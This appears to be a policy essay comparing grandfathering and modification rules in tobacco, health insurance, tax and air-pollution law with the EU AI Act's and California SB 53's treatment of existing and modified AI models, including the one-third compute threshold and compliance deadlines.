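If any change to a product ends its exemption, someone has to decide what the product is. In 2015 the FDA told companies that a new label could make a new product if it made the product "distinct" from the old one. Replacing a star in the logo with a lion might do so, while changing the background from white to cream might not. The FDA also said that selling cigarettes in packs of 24 instead of 20 would make a new product. The largest tobacco companies sued, and some postponed label changes in the meantime.

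In *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sided with the companies on labels and with the FDA on pack size. Judge Amit Mehta found that changing a label didn't make a product new, because Congress had used the word "label" or a variant of it more than 150 times in the act but never in the definition of a new product. Changing the pack size did, because the product was everything in the pack, and 24 cigarettes contain more nicotine than 20. The FDA also had evidence, which the companies didn't challenge, that pack size can affect whether young people start smoking.

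A critique from UCSF (2016) pointed out that a company could now sell Marlboros in teddy bear packages as long as the cigarettes stayed the same. The judge had noted that the FDA could write a separate regulation requiring approval of statements on labels.

A strict rule for AI would have the same problem. If "the model" meant only the weights, a developer would lose its exemption by retraining the model to fix a spelling mistake, but could keep it after removing the filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons.

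### Health plans and the list of changes

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 exempted health insurance plans that existed on 23 March of that year from some of its requirements. Grandfathered plans don't have to offer free preventive care, for example, but grandfathered employer plans can't refuse to cover illnesses that people already have. Employers can enroll new workers in a grandfathered plan if it has always covered at least one person.

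Three federal departments decided which changes would end the exemption. The health department's version is 45 CFR 147.140, and the Labor Department's parallel text is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Preservation of right to maintain existing coverage* (2021). These were the original limits for employers' plans, all measured from 23 March 2010:

| Feature of the plan | Change that ends the exemption |
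|---|---|
| Benefits for a particular condition | Dropping all or substantially all of them |
| Coinsurance (the percentage of a bill that the patient pays) | Any increase |
| Deductible or out-of-pocket limit | An increase greater than medical inflation plus 15 percentage points |
| Copayment (a fixed fee, such as $30 a visit) | An increase greater than both medical inflation plus 15 percentage points and $5 adjusted for medical inflation |
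| Employer's share of the cost | A cut of more than 5 percentage points |
| Annual dollar limit on all benefits | Adding a limit or lowering an existing one |

The limit on coinsurance is the strictest because a patient who pays 20 percent of every bill automatically pays more as prices rise, while a $30 fee stays the same until the employer raises it. The departments gave this explanation in the Federal Register's *Grandfathered Group Health Plans and Grandfathered Group Health Insurance Coverage* (2020).

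Suppose a plan charged $30 to see a specialist in March 2010, and the employer later raises the fee to $40, an increase of 33.3 percent. Medical prices have risen 22.7 percent since 2010, so the limit is 37.7 percent and the plan stays exempt. A few years later the employer raises the fee to $45. That is only 12.5 percent more than $40, but under the regulation, the increase is measured from the original $30, so it is 50 percent. Medical inflation since 2010 has reached 25.3 percent by then, so the limit is 40.3 percent. The $15 increase also exceeds $5 adjusted for inflation, now $6.26, so the plan loses its exemption.

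Because the baseline is fixed, nobody has to decide whether two increases belong to the same project, as EPA does with changes to a factory. Employers must keep records of the plan's 2010 terms for as long as they claim the exemption, so that increases can be measured against them.

The list applies only to changes that leave workers worse off, so an employer can add free preventive care to an exempt plan without losing the exemption. To prevent abuse, the departments also end the exemption if the main purpose of a merger is to bring new people into a grandfathered plan. An AI rule might need a similar provision for a lab that buys a competitor to get its exempt model.

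Applying the rule still takes some judgment, because the regulation sets no numerical threshold for "substantially all." In one of its examples, a plan that covers both counseling and drugs for a mental health condition loses the exemption if it drops the counseling, because counseling is a necessary part of the treatment. Employers and insurers complained that it was often hard to tell what counted as dropping a benefit.

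### How quickly did the exempt plans disappear?

KFF, a health research organization, surveys employers every year. The figures below come from its *Grandfathered Health Plans* (2015 and 2018), except the 2020 results, which come from the Federal Register.

| Year | Covered workers in a grandfathered plan | Firms offering insurance with at least one such plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 36% | 54% |
| 2014 | 26% | 37% |
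| 2015 | 25% | 35% |
| 2017 | 17% | 23% |
| 2018 | 16% | 20% |
| 2020 | 14% | 16% |

The decline had started earlier. In 2011, 72 percent of firms had a grandfathered plan, and among workers at larger firms, enrollment in such plans fell from 53 percent that year to 30 percent in 2013, according to KFF's *Grandfathered Health Plans* (2014). So most of the exempt class disappeared within a few years, even though the law set no end date for the exemption.

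The surveys don't establish how much of this decline the limits caused, since an employer might replace a plan for other reasons. Smaller firms were also often unsure whether their plans were grandfathered. The slowing decline is consistent with a strict trigger, though. The share of workers in grandfathered plans fell by 10 points between 2013 and 2014 and by only 2 points between 2018 and 2020, presumably because the employers who still had exempt plans were those most willing to avoid the listed changes.

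In 2020 the departments made it easier for employers' health plans to stay exempt. Some employers offer high-deductible plans, which let workers put money into a tax-free health savings account. The minimum deductible for these plans rises with inflation, and one commenter warned that an employer might eventually have to give up either the accounts or the exemption. Since June 2021, such a plan can raise its deductible as much as tax law requires and stay exempt.

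The departments also let employers use growth in insurance premiums instead of medical inflation if that gives a higher limit. With premium growth of 36 percent, the limit in the example above would be 51 percent, and the $45 fee would no longer end the exemption. Supporters said losing grandfathered plans could raise workers' premiums by 10 to 40 percent. Opponents said the change would make workers pay more for plans with fewer protections.

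### When does a changed loan become a new one?

Under US tax regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023), a large enough change to a loan's terms counts as exchanging the old loan for a new one. The lender may then have a taxable gain or loss, as if it had sold the loan. This isn't grandfathering, because no new rule is involved, but the tax authorities still have to decide when a changed loan has become a new one.

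Mondaq's *The Learning Annex Debt Modifications and the Tax Law* gives the threshold for a change in a loan's yield (its annual return) as 0.25 percentage points or 5 percent of the old yield, whichever is greater.

On a loan that yields 8 percent, 5 percent of the yield is 0.4 percentage points, so the yield can move between 7.6 and 8.4 percent. If a struggling borrower persuades the lender to accept 7.7 percent, it is still the same loan, but at 7.5 percent it is a new one. On a loan that yields 4 percent, 5 percent of the yield is only 0.2 percentage points, so the larger 0.25-point margin applies and the yield can move between 3.75 and 4.25 percent.

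The Treasury said in the Federal Register (1996) that it chose this approach so that people considering a change to a loan could work out whether it would count as an exchange. Changes outside the listed categories are tested for whether they are economically significant, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by inventing an unlisted kind of change. Tax practitioners writing in Tax Notes called the regulations well drafted but wanted the yield test to be closer to economic reality.

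The rule also needed an exception for a change that lenders and borrowers couldn't avoid. Many contracts set their interest by LIBOR, a benchmark rate that was being discontinued, and replacing it could have counted as creating a new contract. The Treasury proposed the exception in 2019 to limit market disruption, as it recounted in the Federal Register (2022). Under the final version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a lender and borrower can generally replace LIBOR with a rate published by the New York Federal Reserve and keep the same loan for tax purposes.

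### Could a strict trigger work for AI models?

A rule that any change ends an AI model's exemption would be very hard to administer. A developer that released an update every five hours, the pace Cursor described for its coding model, would produce about 1,750 versions a year. In a little over two years, that one product would generate as many reports as the 3,600 that overwhelmed the FDA. If the regulator let each version stay on sale while its report awaited review, the exemption would last as long as the backlog. If it required review before release, developers would have to hold back security fixes along with other updates.

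A list with numerical limits would be easier to comply with, and some evidence from health insurance suggests it can shrink the exempt class quickly. But an employer can calculate whether a $45 fee exceeds the limit before charging anyone. An AI developer can check its planned compute against a limit in the same way, but it can't know how much better a model will be at hacking until it has trained and tested it.

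## Do modification rules keep old systems in service, and would a fixed end date work better?

When Congress exempted existing power plants from its 1977 rules, lawmakers expected most of them to wear out and close within about 30 years. But more than 40 percent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018, according to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022). Economists' standard explanation is that the exemption is worth money, and an owner who replaces the old plant loses it.

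### Why owners wait

Suppose an old plant costs $50 million to run in year 1, and the cost rises by $2 million a year as the equipment wears out. A new plant would cost $60 million a year, including construction, so the owner switches in year 6, when the old plant's cost reaches $60 million. If the government requires pollution controls that add $10 million a year to the cost of a new plant but exempts the old one, the owner waits until year 11, when the old plant's cost reaches $70 million.

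| Emissions in tons a year | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | From year 11 | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 80,000 |
| Strict rule for new plants only | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The rule increases pollution for a decade. After that it cuts pollution by 5,000 tons a year, which offsets the earlier increase by the end of year 14.

The economist Howard Gruenspecht estimated this effect in 1982 for American limits on emissions from new cars. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews his work and later research on rules that treat old and new equipment differently. Gruenspecht calculated that the 1981 limits cut new car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years, because drivers kept their old cars longer. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher for the first four years than they would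 have been without the limits, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start. By 1990 carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5 percent lower and hydrocarbon emissions 15 percent lower. Gruenspecht calculated these figures from estimates of how drivers respond to prices and a separate estimate of what the limits cost, so the extra pollution was not directly observed.

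The harm was brief because cars wear out fairly quickly. Stavins expects it to be worse when equipment lasts a long time, when new equipment is much cleaner than old, and when equipment gets dirtier with age. For power plants, the short-term harm can last decades.

A modification trigger limits the delay but discourages some upgrades that would save fuel. Suppose a better turbine would add $3 million a year to the old plant's costs and save $5 million in fuel. If the law ignored upgrades, the owner would install it, and the $2 million saving would keep the old plant in service for another year. But a plant that costs less to run tends to run more, so its annual emissions may rise and the work may count as a modification. If the owner then had to add controls costing $15 million a year, they would keep the old turbine and burn the extra fuel.

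*The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) describes a similar case at Detroit Edison. The utility wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a design that would have made two units more reliable and more fuel-efficient. In 2000, an EPA regional office ruled that the replacement would be a major modification. To avoid the new-plant requirements, the company agreed to hold the plant's output to its earlier level.

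### Did the exemption delay retirement?

Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue compared electric utilities under stricter and looser air regulation between 1969 and 1983. Stavins reports that they found regulation had raised the age of plants by more than 22 percent, but that older plants mostly did not pollute significantly more. One possible reason is that new coal plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so a replacement might not have been much cleaner. The study measured strictness by what states spent on their air quality agencies, so it can link strict regulation to older plants but can't separate the effect of the exemption from the effects of everything else a strict state does.

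*Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel 2010) instead models the owner's choices. Each year, the owner of a boiler decides whether to scrap it, whether a replacement should burn coal, whether to add a scrubber and how much to run it. Heutel fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. At the start, 87 percent of them were exempt. In the model, ending the exemption in 1985 leads owners to scrap 350 more boilers in the first year, and sulfur dioxide emissions in 1995 are 60 percent lower than if it had stayed.

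That figure depends heavily on how the model represents the standards. Heutel modeled them as a tax on emissions per unit of fuel, which resembles the actual rules. If the standards are modeled as a tax on total emissions, ending the exemption cuts pollution by only about 5 percent, because owners can keep their old boilers and run them less. The model also leaves out the modification trigger, which EPA barely enforced in those years.

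Heutel also tested whether a stricter standard for new plants would backfire as it does in the example above. In the model, a 10 percent stricter standard reduced investment in new boilers, but emissions still fell by 10 percent within ten years. Almost all of the drop in investment was in coal boilers, and owners built about as many of the cleaner oil and gas boilers as before.

*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the boiler study, gives the newest estimate. It compares exempt boilers with regulated ones, using a new dataset of state sulfur dioxide rules. An exempt boiler was 2.4 percentage points less likely to retire in any given year, a 60 percent reduction, and ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. This implies a yearly chance of retirement of about 1.6 percent with the exemption and 4 percent without it. If those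 rates stayed constant, half of a group of boilers would retire within 43 years with the exemption and within 17 years without it.

The team estimated that the extra sulfur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion in damage a year. In their 2022 draft, they had estimated up to $65 billion, even though they found smaller effects on retirement and running hours, so the dollar figure is much less certain than the finding that exempt boilers lasted longer. Exempt boilers are also older by definition, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of age. In the draft, the team reduced this problem by using differences in the rules across boiler sizes and uses.

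The delay doesn't appear in every industry. Heutel cites Arik Levinson's study of printing and paint plants, which found no significant difference in equipment age between states that exempted old plants and states that didn't.

### Did the trigger discourage upgrades?

The evidence here is more mixed. *The Unintended Disincentive In The Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004) examined more than 2,500 decisions about modifying manufacturing plants in New York State and 2,200 about closing them, using data from 1980 to 1990. New Source Review usually costs more to comply with in counties that fail national air standards, so its effect should be strongest there. Plants in those counties were less likely to make modifications, but the rule did little to hasten the closure of dirty plants. One weakness of this comparison is that states must also adopt other measures in those counties,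 and some of these might discourage investment too.

Bushnell and Wolfram studied what happened when EPA began to enforce the trigger seriously. In 1998 the agency demanded records of past work at coal plants, and in 1999 the government started suing utilities. Plants without scrubbers had much more to lose than plants that already had them. From 1998 to 2002, capital spending at the vulnerable plants was 6.1 percent lower than at the others, after adjusting for differences between the plants. Any drop in their fuel efficiency was less than 1 percent, although the coal industry had called the program the greatest barrier to more efficient plants.

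The 6.1 percent figure comes from one version of the analysis, and several other versions showed no statistically significant effect. The final paper, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012), still concluded that enforcement had reduced investment, with no discernible effect on emissions. Five years may be too short for the effects of neglecting equipment to appear, and some evidence suggests that owners caught up on investment once the threat of enforcement receded.

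Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, did find an effect on emissions. They estimated each plant's chance of a lawsuit from its earlier investments and emissions, then tracked monthly emissions from 1996 to 2000 at some of the oldest and dirtiest plants. A plant whose chance of a lawsuit was one standard deviation higher (roughly, a typical gap between plants) cut its emissions by about 10 percent just before the lawsuits began. The plants that the government sued cut theirs by 18 percent on average.

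The two teams' results may differ because they studied different groups of plants. Bushnell and Wolfram's 6.1 percent estimate excludes the old, dirty plants that Keohane and colleagues focused on. The cuts also may not have reduced pollution overall, because the plants belonged to a national trading program for sulfur dioxide. An owner who polluted less at one plant could use the spare allowances at another or sell them.

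Overall, the case that the exemption kept old boilers running is stronger than the case that the trigger made them dirtier.

### Ending the exemption on a fixed date

A sunset takes away the reason to wait. Suppose the exemption in the example ends after year 5, and controls on the old plant would cost $15 million a year. Keeping it would cost $75 million in year 6, so the owner builds the new plant for $70 million. Emissions over the ten years total 55,000 tons instead of 100,000. The owner pays $30 million more than under the open-ended exemption, or about $670 for each ton avoided.

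Some observers have suggested a "birthday provision" for American power plants, under which a unit would have to meet the standards for new plants once its original useful life ended. Nobody had implemented the idea when NACAA, an association of state and local air pollution agencies, described it.

Cities have more experience with end dates. When a city zones a street for housing, an existing workshop there becomes a nonconforming use, which can usually stay if it doesn't expand. Some cities instead give the owner a fixed period to recover the investment before the use has to stop, a method lawyers call amortization. In 1954 a California appeals court upheld a Los Angeles rule that gave a plumbing business five years to leave a residential area. In 1991, in a case about an adult bookstore that had been given 90 days, Pennsylvania's supreme court held that forcing out a lawful existing use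 this way was unconstitutional, however long the owner had.

Amortization gives owners a fair amount of time to recover their investment, without a permanent exemption. But an owner knows more than the city about how long that takes, and has a reason to exaggerate.

Legislators can also postpone an end date, as the EU did for medical devices. It adopted its stricter regulation in 2017 and planned to apply it from May 2020, with the last of the old certificates expiring in May 2024. In April 2020 it delayed the start by a year because of the pandemic. In March 2023 it moved the 2024 deadline to the current dates in 2027 and 2028.

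The main cause of the second extension was a shortage of reviewers. The authorities had to reapprove each notified body before it could certify devices under the new regulation, and this took years. Many manufacturers also applied late or with incomplete files. By late 2022 notified bodies had received about 8,000 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates, while more than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by the deadline. Enforcing the deadline could have left hospitals without devices they needed.

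The 2023 law gave extra time only to manufacturers that had applied for certification by May 2024 and signed an agreement with a notified body by that September. This condition was sensible because a company that did nothing still lost its exemption. But companies that had paid to comply early gained nothing from the delay, so the next group facing a deadline may well be less willing to do the same. Congress similarly relented when it exempted the delayed 737 MAX versions from its deadline on cockpit alerts.

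Owners may also behave worse as the end date approaches. Zhang argues that coal plants may pollute more than usual when their owners expect to retire them. A fixed end date therefore works better if some duties apply before it.

### One standard for old and new

Stavins would rather have old and new plants face the same incentives to cut pollution. The sulfur dioxide trading program that Congress created in 1990 capped total emissions and required old and new plants alike to give up an allowance for every ton they emitted. Owners of existing plants received free allowances based on the fuel those plants burned in 1985–1987, and kept receiving them after closing a plant. This compensated owners for their old investments without rewarding them for keeping old plants open.

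No similar market is available for frontier models because there is no agreed unit of AI risk to trade. But a law could still require developers to guard the weights and monitor the use of both old and new models.

### Would the same thing happen with AI models?

The delay would probably be shorter for frontier models. A power plant can stay profitable for 50 years, but customers often leave a frontier model within months for a better one. A developer that kept an exempt model to avoid a licence would lose business to competitors that didn't. This holds only while new models are much better than old ones, and customers may be happy with an old model for simple, high-volume work such as sorting emails.

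Unlike the plant in the example, a model doesn't wear out, and cheaper chips can make it less expensive to run over time. If a new licensed model required costly monitoring, its developer might move customers to the exempt one. The exempt boilers ran about 1,150 more hours a year, but a boiler can't run more than the 8,760 hours in a year. A developer can run as many copies of an exempt model as its chips allow, so this increase in use could be much larger for AI.

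Developers might also keep building on an exempt model instead of training a new one, much as Cursor built two generations of its coding model on the same Kimi K2.5 weights. If a lenient trigger let descendants inherit the exemption, developers could prefer to start from an old base model because it would come without the new duties. A very strict trigger could instead discourage useful updates, as New Source Review seems to have discouraged modifications in New York.

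The cutoff date could cause problems before it arrives. Clay, Jha and colleagues (2021) point out in *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* that firms may adjust before a law passes, which makes its effects hard to measure. A lab that expected an exemption for existing models could rush to finish a training run before the deadline.

A fixed end date looks more practical for models than for power plants. If most frontier models lose their commercial value within a year or two, ending their exemption after that time would cost developers little. The EU's AI Act already sets a 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models to comply. Few companies train frontier models, so regulators should be able to avoid a backlog as large as the one for medical devices, provided they review each model once and not every daily version.

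Businesses that had built products on the old model and didn't want to retest them would press for an extension. A deadline would also be much harder to enforce for open-weight models. Regulators could order cloud companies to stop hosting one, but they couldn't recall the downloaded copies.

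## What do AI laws say about models that are modified after release?

Under the EU's AI Act, if software that ranks job applicants is on sale before the new rules start, it can stay exempt until somebody significantly changes its design. But a general-purpose model that was on sale early enough must comply by 2 August 2027, whether or not anybody changes it.

The difference comes from the Act's distinction between models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on one or more models. The Act calls a system high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring or law enforcement, or if it affects the safety of certain regulated products. A hiring tool built on another company's general-purpose model can be a high-risk system.

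### Which dates apply now?

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had wanted the start date to depend on the standards being ready, but the European Parliament and national governments insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary.

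The transition rules are in Article 111 of the Act. These are the current dates, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* gives alongside the old wording:

| What is already on the market | Cutoff for counting as old | When it must comply |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed purposes, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | After a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | After a significant change in design |
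| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Same as above | After a significant change in design, or by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Parts of certain large EU government IT systems | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video (duty to mark the output as artificial) | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |

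The Omnibus didn't change the deadline for general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, it delayed both the start of the rules and the cutoff for exemption by 16 months. Under the original Act, a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. Now it can stay exempt as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The delay therefore exempts 16 more months of new products with no fixed end date, and it gives companies a reason to release products just before the cutoff.

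The exemption applies to the design, as it does for aircraft, so a company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the cutoff can keep selling others of the same type and model afterwards. The Omnibus's preamble says this holds as long as the design "remains unchanged", but two sentences later it says that a *significant* change ends the exemption, which leaves the effect of a small bug fix unclear. The binding text of Article 111 mentions only significant changes, so a small fix should not end the exemption.

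### When has a high-risk system changed enough?

The Act has no separate definition of a significant change in design. According to its original preamble, the idea is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act does define. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) examines that definition for CERRE, a think tank on regulation. The CERRE members that supported or gave input to the project include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have an interest in a lenient test.

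A change to a high-risk system counts as a substantial modification if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale, did not foresee or plan the change.
2. The change affects whether the system complies with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

The modified system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. The EU's general guide to product rules lets companies reuse tests of anything the modification didn't affect. Anyone other than the original provider who makes the change becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

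If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and that the first assessment covered are not substantial modifications. The FDA's change control plans for medical devices work similarly. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and a broad one leaves more room for later updates.

This definition is hard to apply to the systems that Article 111 exempts. A system that went on sale before the rules started may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there may be no list of planned changes or record of compliance to compare it with. On a strict reading, no change to such a system was planned, so only the second condition matters. But it is hard to say whether an update "affects compliance" in a system that never had to comply. Regulators could instead ask whether the update creates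 or increases a risk, which is close to the test in the EU's general product guide.

Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer that buys a tool for screening applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. That is probably a substantial modification. These smaller changes are harder to classify:

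- The retailer uses the unchanged tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the tool every so often on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts the results for different groups of people.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cutoff for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly.

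The last example matters most for frontier models. A hiring tool could be exempt while the model inside it is replaced every few months, and it may be unclear after each replacement whether the tool is still the same system. To apply Article 111, someone has to decide whether a new model is a significant change in the tool's design.

Changing one AI system can also affect others that nobody modified. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one program to rate the risk of surgery, and two others use that rating when advising on anesthetic doses and watching for patients getting worse. The maker of the first program recalibrates it for elderly patients under a plan that its assessment covered. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the other two programs now receive ratings unlike those used to validate them. The AI Act's definition applies to each system separately,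 whereas the FAA's rule on changed aircraft would at least require the company to list the affected areas.

Schnurr recommends that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications, as EU regulators have for medical devices, and warns that too broad a definition would discourage companies from improving their systems. Regulators could also check periodically whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though Schnurr offers this only as an option because of the extra paperwork. Predicate creep in medical devices suggests that the checks would be worth the paperwork.

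When another company takes over as provider, the original provider must give it technical documentation, a description of known failures and access for testing, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended law. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### The original developer can keep training

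The Act doesn't say how much change makes a general-purpose model a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) address this. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts when its large pre-training run begins and includes any later development by the same company, or by somebody working for it, before or after release.

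The guidelines also say that the extra time for older models covers their entire lifecycle. Suppose a lab released a model in June 2025 after training it with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 the lab uses another 6 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, and the model becomes far better at programming. It still counts as the June 2025 model, so the lab has until August 2027 to comply. A competitor that released a weaker model in September 2025 had to comply immediately.

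The Commission chose this broad definition because developers distill, merge and compress models, which makes it hard to say whether the result is a new model. For models that aren't exempt, the definition saves developers from repeating the paperwork after every update. They still have to keep the documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk for as long as the model exists.

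For old models, the same definition favors the developer, because no change it makes ends their exemption, even though it is the company best able to modify them. The exemption lasts only until the sunset date.

Added training by the original developer does count toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 3 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, and the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks. The Act's preamble describes this total as training "prior to deployment", but the guidelines call for counting throughout the model's lifecycle.

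Even in August 2027, older models will not have to meet every standard in full. Their developers don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn data where that is impossible for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where finding it would be a disproportionate burden. Developers do have to disclose and justify these gaps. This follows Shavell's argument that it makes little sense to require an owner to redo expensive work.

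The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, test models and have them withdrawn from the market. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

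### The one-third rule for everyone else

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of a new model if its changes significantly alter the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission considers a change significant if it took more than one third of the compute that went into the original model.

The Commission gives several reasons for the line:

- A change of that size can be expected to alter the model enough for regulators and other companies to need new documentation.
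- It has probably used a lot of new data, which may raise copyright questions.
- If the original model poses systemic risk, its developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect that risk.

The last reason also implies that the original developer should anticipate the effects of smaller changes, which is a heavy responsibility for a company that publishes its model weights.

The threshold is a proportion because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a fixed set of examples takes roughly 100 times as much compute for a model with a trillion weights as for one with 10 billion. A fixed FLOP threshold would therefore cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones.

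Developers often keep training compute secret, so a modifier may not know how much the original model took. If the modifier can't estimate it either, the fallback threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

The table applies these rules to the June 2025 model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is 2 × 10^25.

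| Who trains it further | Added compute (FLOP) | Line (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company that knows the original figure | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Not the provider of a new model |
| Another company that can't know or estimate it | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Provider of a new model, which must comply immediately |
| Another company that knows the original figure | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Provider of a new model, which must comply immediately |
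| The original developer | 1.5 × 10^25 | None | Same model, which must comply by August 2027 |
| The original developer | 6 × 10^26 | None | Same model, which must comply by August 2027 |

The first two companies do the same work, but only one knows the original figure. That company has used 25 percent of the figure and stays under its threshold, while the other has used four and a half times the fallback threshold. The fallback is cautious and gives modifiers a reason to ask for the figure, but the original developer has no obvious reason to share it with a potential competitor.

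Companies whose modifications cross the threshold can't use the original model's extra time to comply. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* explains that the Commission treats crossing the threshold as the release of a new model. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) shows the same outcome in a diagram of a "legacy" model and its modified descendant. The new provider's documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk.

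The test relies on estimates, and the guidelines accept any method that the company believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports. A company could honestly estimate its added compute at 2 × 10^25, exactly at the threshold, when the real figure was 2.6 × 10^25, or 43 percent of the original. Appraisals of flooded houses cause a similar problem near the 50 percent threshold.

It can also be unclear who made the modification. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model over the internet without giving them the weights. The guidelines say control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the developer counts as the modifier. If the developer is the modifier, the one-third threshold doesn't apply.

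### What the critics say

When the Commission published the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach the one-third compute threshold and described it as mainly forward-looking. That can change quickly, as the additional training for Cursor's Composer 2.5 used about 17 times the threshold amount of compute.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue for combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", in which the modifier works out whether its change creates new risks or makes existing ones worse. In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a chatbot using human feedback but leaves out the warning signs of a mental health crisis, and the chatbot gives a user harmful advice. That fine-tuning could use far less than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

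They also want the original developer to keep and test the base model, and the modifier to test the modified model in the setting where people will use it. If the modified model gives a dangerous answer and the base model doesn't, the modification is the likely cause.

The Commission's partial answer is that many companies, some of them small, need a test they can apply easily. It accepts that compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but compute is fairly simple to estimate, whereas listing every relevant capability would not be feasible. The one-third threshold is also only indicative. A smaller modification can still make a company the provider of a new model if the model's capabilities or systemic risk change significantly.

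In practice, companies may largely ignore that possibility. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it identifies as using more than one third of the original compute. A company using 30 percent would reasonably conclude from the FAQ that it had not become a provider. Neither document is binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

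Hacker and Holweg's test would catch more of the dangerous small changes, but it would bring back the uncertainty power plant owners faced over which repairs were "routine". Modifiers would also judge their own changes, as device makers do. A compute threshold for large changes, plus specific tests for a few serious dangers in smaller ones, would give companies more certainty than an open-ended scan.

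Neither the one-third line nor the fallback deals with a series of modifications. If three companies modify a model one after another, and each adds 30 percent of the original compute, the final model has had 90 percent more training compute than the original, but none of the three has crossed the line. The guidelines also don't specify whether one company has to add up its own successive modifications. EPA and FEMA have both had to deal with owners who could split a project into exempt pieces.

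Schnurr is more concerned about the rules covering too much. A company that modifies a model only for internal use generally does not count as its provider, unless the use is essential to a service for others, the use affects people's rights, or the model poses systemic risk. A modified model used internally might gradually become essential to a service that customers use, without the company noticing that its legal position had changed.

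Schnurr also says it is unclear when testing becomes a release. Developers often put unreleased models on public comparison sites or give selected customers a preview. If that counts as placing a model on the market, a model that appeared on such a site in July 2025 and went on general sale that September could have until 2027 to comply. If it doesn't, the developer had to comply from September 2025.

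### How do American states handle it?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A lab that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^25 therefore has a frontier model. The EU also adds up the original developer's changes for its systemic risk threshold, but not to decide whether an old model has become new.

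SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A model released in 2025 therefore needs no report until its developer substantially modifies it. The law doesn't define "substantially modified," so the developer first decides whether a change qualifies. With updates arriving every few hours, a lab could easily consider each one insubstantial.

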